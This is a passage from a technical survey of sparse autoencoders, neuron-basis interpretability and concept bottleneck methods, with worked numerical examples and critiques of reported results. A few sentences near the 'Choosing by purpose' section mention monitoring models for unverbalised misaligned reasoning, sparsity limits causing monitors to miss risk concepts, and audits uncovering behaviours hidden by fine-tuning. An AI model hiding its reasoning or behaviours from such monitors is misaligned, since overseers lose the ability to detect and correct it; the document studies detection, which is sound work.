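A softmax also suits some concepts better than others. If a bird shows two marks equally clearly, each gets 0.5, but if it shows four, each gets 0.25. The activation of "red breast" then depends on how many other marks the bird has, which is a form of leakage. Semenov and colleagues mention two related designs that may avoid this. Alukaev and colleagues use a Gumbel sigmoid, which gives each concept a separate, nearly yes/no value. Panousis and Chatzis use layers in which units compete within small groups, which would suit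 sets of alternatives such as wing colours.

### The curve of reconstruction against sparsity

Researchers usually choose the number of active features (L0) for a sparse autoencoder by training several that differ only in this number and plotting reconstruction error against it. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) uses a typical range for Gemma 2 2B: 40, 80, 160, 320 or 640 active features out of about 16,000.

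Reconstruction error falls more slowly as L0 grows. Suppose an activation vector is the sum of four perpendicular features with activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1, so its squared length is 16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30. An SAE that keeps only the largest feature misses 14 of the 30, or 47%. Keeping two features misses 17%, and keeping three misses 3%. Real activations have a long tail of small contributions, so there is seldom an obvious L0 at which to stop adding features.

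Reconstruction error also doesn't show how much the missing part matters to the model. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) therefore reports the share of the loss recovered,

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}},$$

where the three values are the model's prediction loss with the layer's activations set to zero, with the SAE's output in their place, and with the original activations. If these losses are 11.5, 2.0 and 1.5, the share is 9.5 / 10 = 95%.

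Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that raising a language model's loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than raising it from 4.5 to 5.0. He estimated that inserting a single sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually made the model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a computation across several layers takes several SAEs, which could degrade the model further.

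Leo Gao, who led the work on GPT-4's SAEs, agreed with Bushnaq that the share of loss recovered is misleadingly high. Gao proposed also judging SAEs by how well people can explain when each feature is active. Adding active features is worthwhile only as long as people can still explain them.

### Splitting and absorption

Too strict a limit can change what the features mean. Suppose the activations for every bird photograph include a "bird" direction, and those for sparrows and gulls also include a "sparrow" or "gull" direction. If the three directions are perpendicular, the activation vectors are (1, 1, 0) for a sparrow, (1, 0, 1) for a gull and (1, 0, 0) for any other bird.

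An SAE that allows two active features can reconstruct every photograph with separate features for "bird", "sparrow" and "gull". If only one feature can be active, the same dictionary leaves an error of 1 on every sparrow and gull. Training can remove this error by changing the "sparrow" and "gull" features to (0.71, 0.71, 0) and (0.71, 0, 0.71), which include the "bird" direction. The "bird" feature is then active only on other birds. This is absorption, as in the earlier text example of "short" and "starts with S".

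If 40% of the birds are sparrows and 40% are gulls, the "bird" feature now detects only the remaining 20%. If sparrows and gulls are the only birds in the collection, the "bird" feature is never active, and the general concept has split into two specific ones. Splitting is harmless for someone who wants to find gulls, but someone who wants to find or remove everything about birds needs the whole set of bird features.

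Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so the curve doesn't reveal the problem. The images that activate the "bird" feature most don't reveal it either, because they all show birds. The problem appears only when testers start from a labelled set of birds, including sparrows and gulls, and count how many fail to activate the feature. The new "sparrow" and "gull" features also have a cosine similarity of 0.5, which is another clue.

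### Signals that are nearly always active

Other information is hard to describe sparsely because it is relevant to almost every token. Sun and colleagues studied dense SAE features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens, and found that they tend to come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. SAE activations can't be negative, so an SAE needs two features to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. One feature of such a pair will often be active, and it counts toward the limit on active features. If ten pairs each have one active feature in an SAE that allows 40, only 30 are left for everything else.

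Many dense features have identifiable functions that don't correspond to a topic. One is active on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it influences most begin with R. Others hardly affect which token the model ranks highest but help regulate its confidence. Removing one pair of these features made the model's predictions more confident.

Some dense features seem to represent different subjects in different texts, like the pair that separated "casino facts" from "looking for a buyer". Sun and colleagues steered the model with such pairs and had a language model judge which feature of the pair each continuation matched. For the 11 pairs that steered most reliably, the judge rated 2% to 5% of the continuations unclear when comparing them with examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when comparing them with examples from other texts. A name based on one text would therefore be of little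 use for the next, although the team could not rule out that these features have a general meaning that is hard to describe.

### A dense path beside the sparse one

If part of the activation is dense by nature, a designer can give it a separate route. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference, add a small linear path to an SAE. The reconstruction can be written as

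$$\hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b + UVx ,$$

where $V$ reduces the activation vector to a few numbers and $U$ turns them back into a full-length vector. On a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, they used 24 numbers. This reduced the number of dense features by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, the remaining features also did better on two of the SAEBench tests, sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation.

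The team then removed the part of the activations that the new path had learned. The model's prediction loss rose to 7.5 times its usual value, compared with 2.8 times when they removed the top 24 principal components, which span nearly the same directions. These figures show that the model depends on this part, but they don't measure how much information it holds. Guessing evenly among Gemma 2's roughly 256,000 possible tokens gives a loss of about 12.5. If the usual loss is above 1.7, as expected for a model of this size, the damaged model did worse than guessing. Removing this part therefore probably kept the model's later layers from working properly.

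Another test is more informative about what the path holds. A classifier identified the subject of exam questions from the activations with 98.7% accuracy. Removing 2,048 sparse features related to the subject hardly changed this accuracy, but removing the 24-dimensional part reduced it to chance.

An explanation that lists only sparse features can therefore omit something as basic as the subject of a text. Readers can see from the dense path that something is missing, but they can't tell what, because its 24 numbers are active on every token and have no names.

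### Concepts on curved surfaces

The limit on active features is also based on the assumption that each concept is a single direction. In Prieto and colleagues' experiment, the months formed a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE can approximate the circle with features pointing to different places on it. If $n$ features are evenly spaced and only one can be active, the SAE misses up to $\sin^2(180^\circ/n)$ of the squared length. That is 7% for 12 features and 0.8% for 36. Adding features always reduces this error, so a larger dictionary tends to split the circle into smaller pieces.

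*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the number of active blocks, which are small groups of directions. Its basic method keeps the $k$ blocks with the largest overall activation. All the directions in a chosen block can be active, with positive or negative values. One block of two directions can represent the whole circle exactly. The size of the block's overall activation shows that the concept is present, and the values inside the block show where on the circle the input lies.

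The first test used artificial data made by adding up known circles, spheres and other shapes. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary SAE. The data was generated from the same assumptions the method makes, so this tests whether the method works when those assumptions hold.

In the image model DINOv3, blocks of several directions described the activations more compactly than single directions did, counting the information needed to state which blocks are active and what values they take. The concepts typically had two to four dimensions. In InceptionV1, the curve detectors, often cited as units with one clear meaning, respond to different parts of a single continuous surface.

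In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary SAEs handle such shapes. They trained SAEs with 512 features on artificial mixtures of known shapes in 128 dimensions. A small, consistent group of features captured each shape best when about four features could be active at once. With fewer, the SAE spread each shape over unrelated groups of features. With more, many redundant features became active for each point and individual features grew less specific, which the paper calls dilution.

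Bhalla and colleagues also found curved arrangements of ages, temperatures, weekdays and colours in Llama 3.1 8B. Gradually moving the activations from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes. The SAEs they studied represented the shapes through a mixture of narrow and overlapping features. To find features that belong together, they looked for ones that were active together more or less often than chance would predict. Comparing the features' directions alone did not always reveal these groups.

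When directions are grouped into blocks, the limit applies to the number of active blocks. Ten active blocks of three directions each involve 30 numbers, but a reader may still see ten concepts if someone has worked out what the positions within each block mean.

### Are ordinary neurons readable enough?

All these methods assume that a network's own units are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues thought that units with one meaning were rare in large language models. In late 2026, researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and in a fellowship programme at Anthropic challenged this view. They studied neurons, the units in the wide layers that apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately.

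In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations) in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main job. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and notes that the share with one main job depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as "one thing".

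The essay also disputes that superposition explains the mixed units in InceptionV1. Cammarata retrained the network with architectural improvements, and 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions of the network covered broader concepts, such as all cars rather than a particular type, instead of combining unrelated ones. Many neurons that look mixed may have first detected one pattern and then expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself".

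In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons matter at once in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts to zero raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. The team also had AI agents describe neurons. A judge that read a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active on a passage, but the inactive passages were random text, which is usually easy to rule out. In a harder test, the team replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

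Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This is a weaker claim than Cammarata's, because it holds even if a neuron contributes tennis in one text and contract law in another.

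The neuron study's results also depend on the J-lens, a tool that translates a direction inside the model into the words it makes more likely. The J-lens averages measurements over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are very noisy and corrupt this average. Their improved version discards most of these positions, but it came out only shortly before the neuron study.

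Readable neurons don't necessarily give short explanations. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each must keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, an average of about 4,600 in each of the largest model's 62 layers. The Goodfire figure also looks less sparse when it includes the subnetwork that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. The model then keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

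An SAE uses a few hundred features or fewer to describe a layer, but it usually loses much more of the model's performance, so these counts aren't directly comparable. For a single output, the number of neurons that matter can be far smaller. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced which units cause particular outputs and found that neurons explain them as sparsely as SAE features do.

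It is also unclear how well the descriptions apply to unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on gibberish, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. Such tests matter because people want interpretability most when a model behaves unexpectedly.

If the findings hold up, nobody needs an SAE just to get units with one main meaning. Neurons are already part of the model, so using them involves no second network to train, no reconstruction error, and no new dictionary each time the training is repeated. But neurons can't replace a dictionary for the state that passes from one layer to the next. No nonlinear function is applied to each unit of that state, so describing it still requires directions.

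### Choosing by purpose

The right number of active concepts depends on what they will be used for, and practical aims are becoming more important in the field. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from fully decomposing models and towards work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

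For auditing known risks, developers should start with named concepts and labelled examples. They should exempt risk concepts from any limit on active concepts, because the limit can hide a risk. If a layer keeps only its 32 largest activations and "medical emergency" ranks 33rd, the layer sets it to zero and the monitor misses it. If people must also review the system's classifications, an NEC of about five keeps the explanations short, but a random layer should do clearly worse at the same setting. Without labels, neurons are a reasonable substitute for named concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and effects. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

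When looking for new concepts, it helps to try several limits on the number of active features, because a single limit can split one concept and dilute another. A sensible order is to examine the neurons first, since this requires no extra training, and then train SAEs with, say, 40, 160 and 640 active features. A concept that appears at several settings is less likely to be a product of the limit. Features that are active on most inputs are worth examining separately, as are groups of features that may form one curved concept. Comparing a model with an earlier version of itself can narrow the search. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the originals, which helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden.

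When the goal is to control a model, the number of concepts active in the layer matters less than whether an edit works on new inputs. In Shone and Dunlap's tests, steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Hewitt showed that a direction can have different effects at different strengths, so developers should test an edit at the strength they plan to use. For a curved concept, moving along the curve is better than pushing in one direction. Fel and colleagues used this method to control the images a diffusion model generates.

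Removing a concept completely is harder than strengthening it. A sparse code may offer a short list of features to switch off, but when Deng and colleagues switched off 2,048 features, the subject of the text was still there. After such an edit, developers should train a new classifier on the remaining activations to check whether the concept is gone.

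## Combining named concepts with discovered features

A concept layer has a unit for each concept its developers listed and none for any other. An SAE can find concepts that nobody listed, but it may have no feature for one that a user needs. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (CVPR 2026). They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on a CLIP image model's activations for ImageNet photographs, then used a naming tool, CLIP-Dissect, to give each feature the best-fitting name from a list. With a list of 4,729 concepts written for ImageNet, 27% of the concepts were not assigned to any feature. With another list of 7,827 concepts, the share was 45%.

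These shares are rough. A concept counts as present if it is the best available name for even one feature, however poor the fit. A concept can also look missing because the list contains a near-synonym. For example, if a list contains both "car" and "automobile", all the car features may be named "car", leaving "automobile" unused.

Researchers have tried combining the two systems either by discovering features, naming them and using them as a concept layer, or by adding labelled concepts to an SAE. Both approaches are possible because concept layers and SAEs, as Rocchi and colleagues argue, describe an input by how much of each learned direction it contains. Steerling-8B learns its known and discovered parts together with the language model, while the methods below start from a network that is already trained.

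### Discovering first and naming afterwards

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, introduced the first approach. They trained an SAE on CLIP's vectors for a large collection of web images, without using any labels. To name a feature, they compared its direction $p$ with CLIP's text vectors $T(v)$ for the 20,000 most common English words, and took the closest word:

$$\text{name} = \arg\max_{v}\ \cos\big(p, T(v)\big).$$

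The method therefore needs CLIP or a similar image-text model. For each new task, the team kept the features and trained only a linear output layer on labelled images, with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights.

| Images | Label-free CBM | LaBo | Discover-then-Name | Linear classifier on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67.5% | 68.9% | 72.9% | 73.3% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 49.0% | Not reported | 53.5% | 53.4% |
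| CIFAR-10 | 86.4% | 87.9% | 87.6% | 88.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.1% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.3% |

One set of features served all four tasks, while the other two bottlenecks used a separate concept list for each task. The accuracy is weak evidence that the feature names are right, because the output layer can undo the change of representation, as it can with random concepts. Any SAE with a good reconstruction can therefore come close to the linear classifier, whatever its features are called. The penalty on the output weights makes this harder but not impossible.

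The team tested the names separately. People looked at the images that activated a feature most and judged whether the images shared a recognisable idea and whether the name fitted. The features generally did better than CLIP's own units on both questions. Features far from any word vector did worse. Some had no recognisable idea, but those still got a name because some word is always closest. On photographs with labelled attributes, the features' overlap with the labels was 18.3 out of 100, compared with 22.0 for searching CLIP with the attribute names.

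The names also depend on which words are in the vocabulary. Two features were called "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the team added those two phrases to the vocabulary, each feature got the correct name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges. A reader who saw "prague" in an explanation would probably conclude that the model had recognised the city.

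An intervention gave better evidence for the names. The team trained a classifier on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water, and allowed it five concepts per class. Keeping only the concepts related to birds raised accuracy on land birds over water from 71.3% to 86.6%, and on water birds over land from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing those concepts cut both accuracies to below 29%. The names were therefore good enough to separate birds from backgrounds, which is easier than most distinctions a bird expert would care about.

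*Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study. The results supported the main ideas, but less fully than the original paper suggested, and many of the active features did not seem to match their names. The team used less data, which may account for part of the difference. Only about 68% of the links to the SAE's training images still worked, and the team used a tenth of the scene photographs.

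Byrman and colleagues also proposed a remedy, an extra training step that pulls each feature's direction towards the CLIP vector of its name. At the strength they chose, the average cosine similarity between the two reached about 0.54. People found the resulting concepts significantly easier to interpret, but accuracy fell slightly. At full strength the similarity reaches about 1, so the dictionary becomes just a list of word vectors and cannot include any concept that the vocabulary lacks.

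### Relabelling the discovered concepts

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis and colleagues deal with wrong names differently. They treat each name as a guess about the feature and use the SAE only to identify which concepts a network has learned. The network can be any image classifier.

GPT-4.1 proposes a name for the feature after seeing ten images that strongly activate it and ten that do not activate it. Five of the non-activating images closely resemble the activating ones, so the name must be specific enough to distinguish them. The team merges concepts with almost identical names. GPT-4.1 then marks each concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 images, and the team trains a new concept layer on those marks. The resulting models were more accurate than earlier concept bottlenecks with equally sparse explanations.

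The new units should match their names as well as the labels allow, but they may no longer match what the network learned. For example, if a feature responds to red birds on snow and is named "red bird", the new unit learns to detect red birds anywhere. The explanation then omits the snow, even if the original network relied on it.

### Rebuilding an image from phrases

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, also use an SAE to find candidate concepts, but they then describe each image directly in terms of CLIP's text vectors. Their method has three steps:

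1. One language model describes the images that activate each SAE feature most. Another condenses the descriptions into short phrases and rates them, with low ratings for anything that is not visible, does not help to tell the classes apart, or describes the background.
2. A selection algorithm adds one phrase at a time, choosing whichever most improves the reconstruction of CLIP's image vectors from the phrases' text vectors. It skips any phrase whose vector is a combination of those already chosen.
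3. For each image, a sparse coding algorithm finds a few phrases whose weighted sum comes close to the image's vector.

If $c_j$ is the text vector of phrase $j$, the image vector is

$$I = \sum_j w_j c_j + \varepsilon ,$$

where the weights $w_j$ are the concept scores and $\varepsilon$ is the residual. The team discards the residual and classifies the sum alone, so nothing outside the phrases can affect the output directly.

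The method loses very little accuracy. It averaged 87.0% over the 11 collections used to test LaBo, compared with 87.4% for the linear classifier and 85.7% for LaBo. On three of the collections, with a smaller CLIP model, it averaged 76.9%, compared with 74.5% for Discover-then-Name. Accuracy rose little beyond 300 concepts. It fell when the concepts came from a different image network, which suggests that the discovery step finds something specific to the network being explained.

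However, a phrase's weight depends on which other phrases the algorithm uses. Suppose "bird" has the vector (1, 0), "red bill" has (0.8, 0.6), and an image has (1, 0.2). With "bird" alone, the best weight is 1. With both phrases, the weight for "bird" drops to 0.73 and "red bill" gets 0.33, although the image is the same. For an image at (1, −0.3), the weights are 1.4 and −0.5. The usual version of the algorithm allows negative weights, and it isn't obvious how a reader should interpret a negative weight for "red bill".

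In a survey of 39 volunteers, explanations from the full method got better ratings than those based on a language model's general knowledge. But some of the paper's examples are odd. The top phrase for a Tibetan terrier, a shaggy dog, was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes". The second, "an animal with a black-tipped tail", was also among the top phrases for a cockerel.

Dropping phrases about backgrounds also carries a risk. If CLIP's vectors for water birds usually contain some "water", the algorithm may account for it with a phrase such as "webbed feet". The explanation would then look sound even though the background still influenced the answer. Discover-then-Name kept its background concepts, so its developers could find and remove them.

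Networks with many discovered concepts can still give short explanations. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2025) describes a method that selects concepts separately for each input and, in one setting, used about 1.4% of the available concepts.

### Adding wanted concepts to a sparse autoencoder

Kulkarni and colleagues took the second approach. To build their CB-SAE, they start with a trained SAE, delete the features that score worst on two measures, and add units for concepts the user has listed.

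The interpretability measure is how strongly CLIP-Dissect matches a feature's activations to CLIP's scores for the feature's assigned name. To measure steerability, the team set one feature to a high value and asked LLaVA, which processes images with CLIP, for a one-word description of a blank white image. They then measured how close the answer was in meaning to the feature's name. A feature called "dishwasher" produced "Dishwasher", while one called "file cabinet" produced "Fax". The second feature might reliably steer LLaVA towards fax machines, but it would still get a low score because the answer is compared with its assigned name.

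| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| **High interpretability** | 19.9% | 18.8% |
| **Low interpretability** | 36.3% | 25.0% |

About 81% of the features scored below their dictionary's average on at least one measure, but every dictionary has features below its own average. With the steerability threshold fixed instead at the average score of CLIP's ordinary units, the share of features that did well on both measures rose from 19% to 29%.

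The table shows little relation between interpretability and steerability. About 39% of features were above average for interpretability and 44% for steerability. If the measures were unrelated, 17% would be above average on both, and the actual figure was only slightly higher. This agrees with the language-model results in AxBench, where good detectors were often poor at steering.

To prune the SAE, Kulkarni and colleagues added the two scores for each feature and kept the best 30,000. They then added about 2,200 units for concepts from the ImageNet list that no kept feature was named after. If $z'$ holds the activations of the kept features and $c$ the new concept scores, the reconstruction is

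$$\hat v = D'_{\text{sae}}\, z' + b + D_{\text{cb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(c),$$

where the columns of the two matrices are the feature and concept directions, $b$ is a constant vector, and only the five largest concept scores count.

The kept features stay fixed while the concept part trains on three losses. The first is the reconstruction error. The second makes each concept score follow CLIP's score for the concept's name, so no human labels are needed. The third feeds the reconstruction back through the concept encoder and checks that it recovers the right concepts, which is meant to make the concept directions useful for steering.

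A unit is trained for a concept the user wants only if no kept feature already has that concept's name. If a kept feature has the name but represents the concept poorly, the user still has to use that feature.

### Where the reported gains come from

The paper reports average gains over the original SAE of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability, across the image generator UnCLIP and two versions of LLaVA. For the first version of LLaVA, the CLIP-Dissect score rose from 0.154 to 0.244 (58%) and the image-similarity score MS rose from 0.517 to 0.556 (8%), an average gain of 33%.

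The reported steerability gain appears to contain an error. For the second version of LLaVA, the two steerability scores rose by 7.3% and 6.8%, but the paper gives their average as 14.0%, which is about their sum. Using 7.0% lowers the overall gain to 12.2%. The gain ranged from 27.5% for the first version of LLaVA to 2.1% for UnCLIP.

Separate scores for each group of units, again for the first LLaVA model, show what produced the gains:

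| Units | Interpretability | Steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| Added concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Finished CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Deleting the low-scoring features accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It raised average interpretability from 0.154 to 0.238, while adding the concepts raised it only to 0.244 and slightly lowered average steerability. Removing the worst items raises any average, and the team chose which features to delete using much the same measures they later used to judge the result.

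The added concepts have the highest interpretability, but their training gives them an advantage on this measure because they are trained to match the scores of one CLIP model and tested on their agreement with a larger one. The improvement over the original SAE also held with five other image-text models, though these could share some of CLIP's mistakes. Some of the new units still fail at steering; for example, activating "canine" made LLaVA answer "computer".

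Pruning also removes the features that are hardest to name, and these carry a lot of the information. The paper calls the features that were low on both measures "largely inactive", but its appendix shows that switching one of them off increased the reconstruction error about four times as much as switching off a feature that was high on both. After pruning, the reconstruction loss pushes the concept units to make up for the missing information. This makes leakage more likely, and none of the paper's measures would detect it.

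Steerability did not carry over between models either. For the 1,329 concepts that appeared in both the LLaVA and UnCLIP versions, the correlation between the two steerability scores was only 0.06. Some difference is expected because the two models use different CLIP layers, but a good score on one model is no reason to expect the concept to steer another well.

An SAE may be unnecessary for someone who needs only the listed concepts. A version with only the concept part scored higher than the full CB-SAE on interpretability (0.308) but somewhat lower on steerability (0.238).

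### Concepts with a location

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives each named concept a score for whether it is present in the image and a map of where it is. An image-text model supplies the presence labels, and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, supplies the maps.

The team first trains the concept part to predict these labels, then to reconstruct the network's activations from them. They then train 36 "free" units to reconstruct what is left. This order keeps the free units from taking over the reconstruction before the named concepts have learned anything.

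In a test on faces, the concept part reconstructed the background with 1.4 to 1.5 times as much error as the face. An older method without location labels had about the same error on both. The maps therefore helped keep the background out of concepts such as "beard". They are less suitable for a concept such as "abandoned", which has no outline.

Ding and colleagues also corrected some wrong gender predictions by raising the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" in pictures of men and lowering them in pictures of women. This shows that the scores affect the output, but they had to know the right answer to decide whether to raise or lower each score.

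The paper describes the named and free parts as orthogonal, but no term in the training losses enforces this. The free units receive all the activations and learn whatever reduces the remaining error. If a presence score and an outline don't capture a beard's colour, a free unit may well encode beards again.

### How a failed combination shows

| Method | Labels it needs | What it can discover | What it leaves unexplained |
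|---|---|---|---|
| Discover-then-Name | Task labels and a vocabulary | Anything in CLIP's image vectors | Features that no word fits |
| Relabelled SAE concepts | Task labels and a language model's concept labels | Concepts learned by any image classifier | Differences between a feature and its name |
| Image vectors from phrases | Task labels and a language model's phrases | Concepts that the language model can describe | The discarded residual |
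| CB-SAE | A concept list and CLIP's scores | Anything in the kept features | What the deleted features carried |
| Concept-SAE | Presence labels and outlines | Up to 36 further features | Free units without a clear meaning |

A combined layer can contain the same concept twice. Comparing activations on new images is a better test for this than comparing names. If the two "bridges" features respond to the same photographs, one is redundant, but if they respond to different kinds of bridge, the name is too broad. For a labelled concept such as "beard", testers can also train a classifier to detect it from the discovered units alone. If the classifier succeeds, setting the named unit to zero may not remove the concept from the model. A penalty that keeps the named and discovered parts distinct helps only with the kinds of overlap it measures.

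Names can also fail on new data. In *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual checks, CLIP similarity and looking at examples, do not measure whether a description is faithful to the feature. The mismatches Byrman and colleagues found were among active features, and the most neatly named features may hardly affect the output, so testers should sample features by how much they contribute to real decisions.

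The model may also rely entirely on the discovered units for its predictions. To check, researchers can keep the trained model fixed, replace every named unit's activation with its average, and then do the same for the discovered units. Suppose accuracy is normally 90%, falls to 89% without the named concepts, and falls to 35% without the discovered ones. The named concepts then contribute little to the predictions, even if they are accurate. For CB-SAE, ImageNet accuracy with the reconstructed activations was 73.8%, almost the same as the original SAE's 74.1%. Testing the pruned SAE without its concept units would show how much of that accuracy the named concepts supply.
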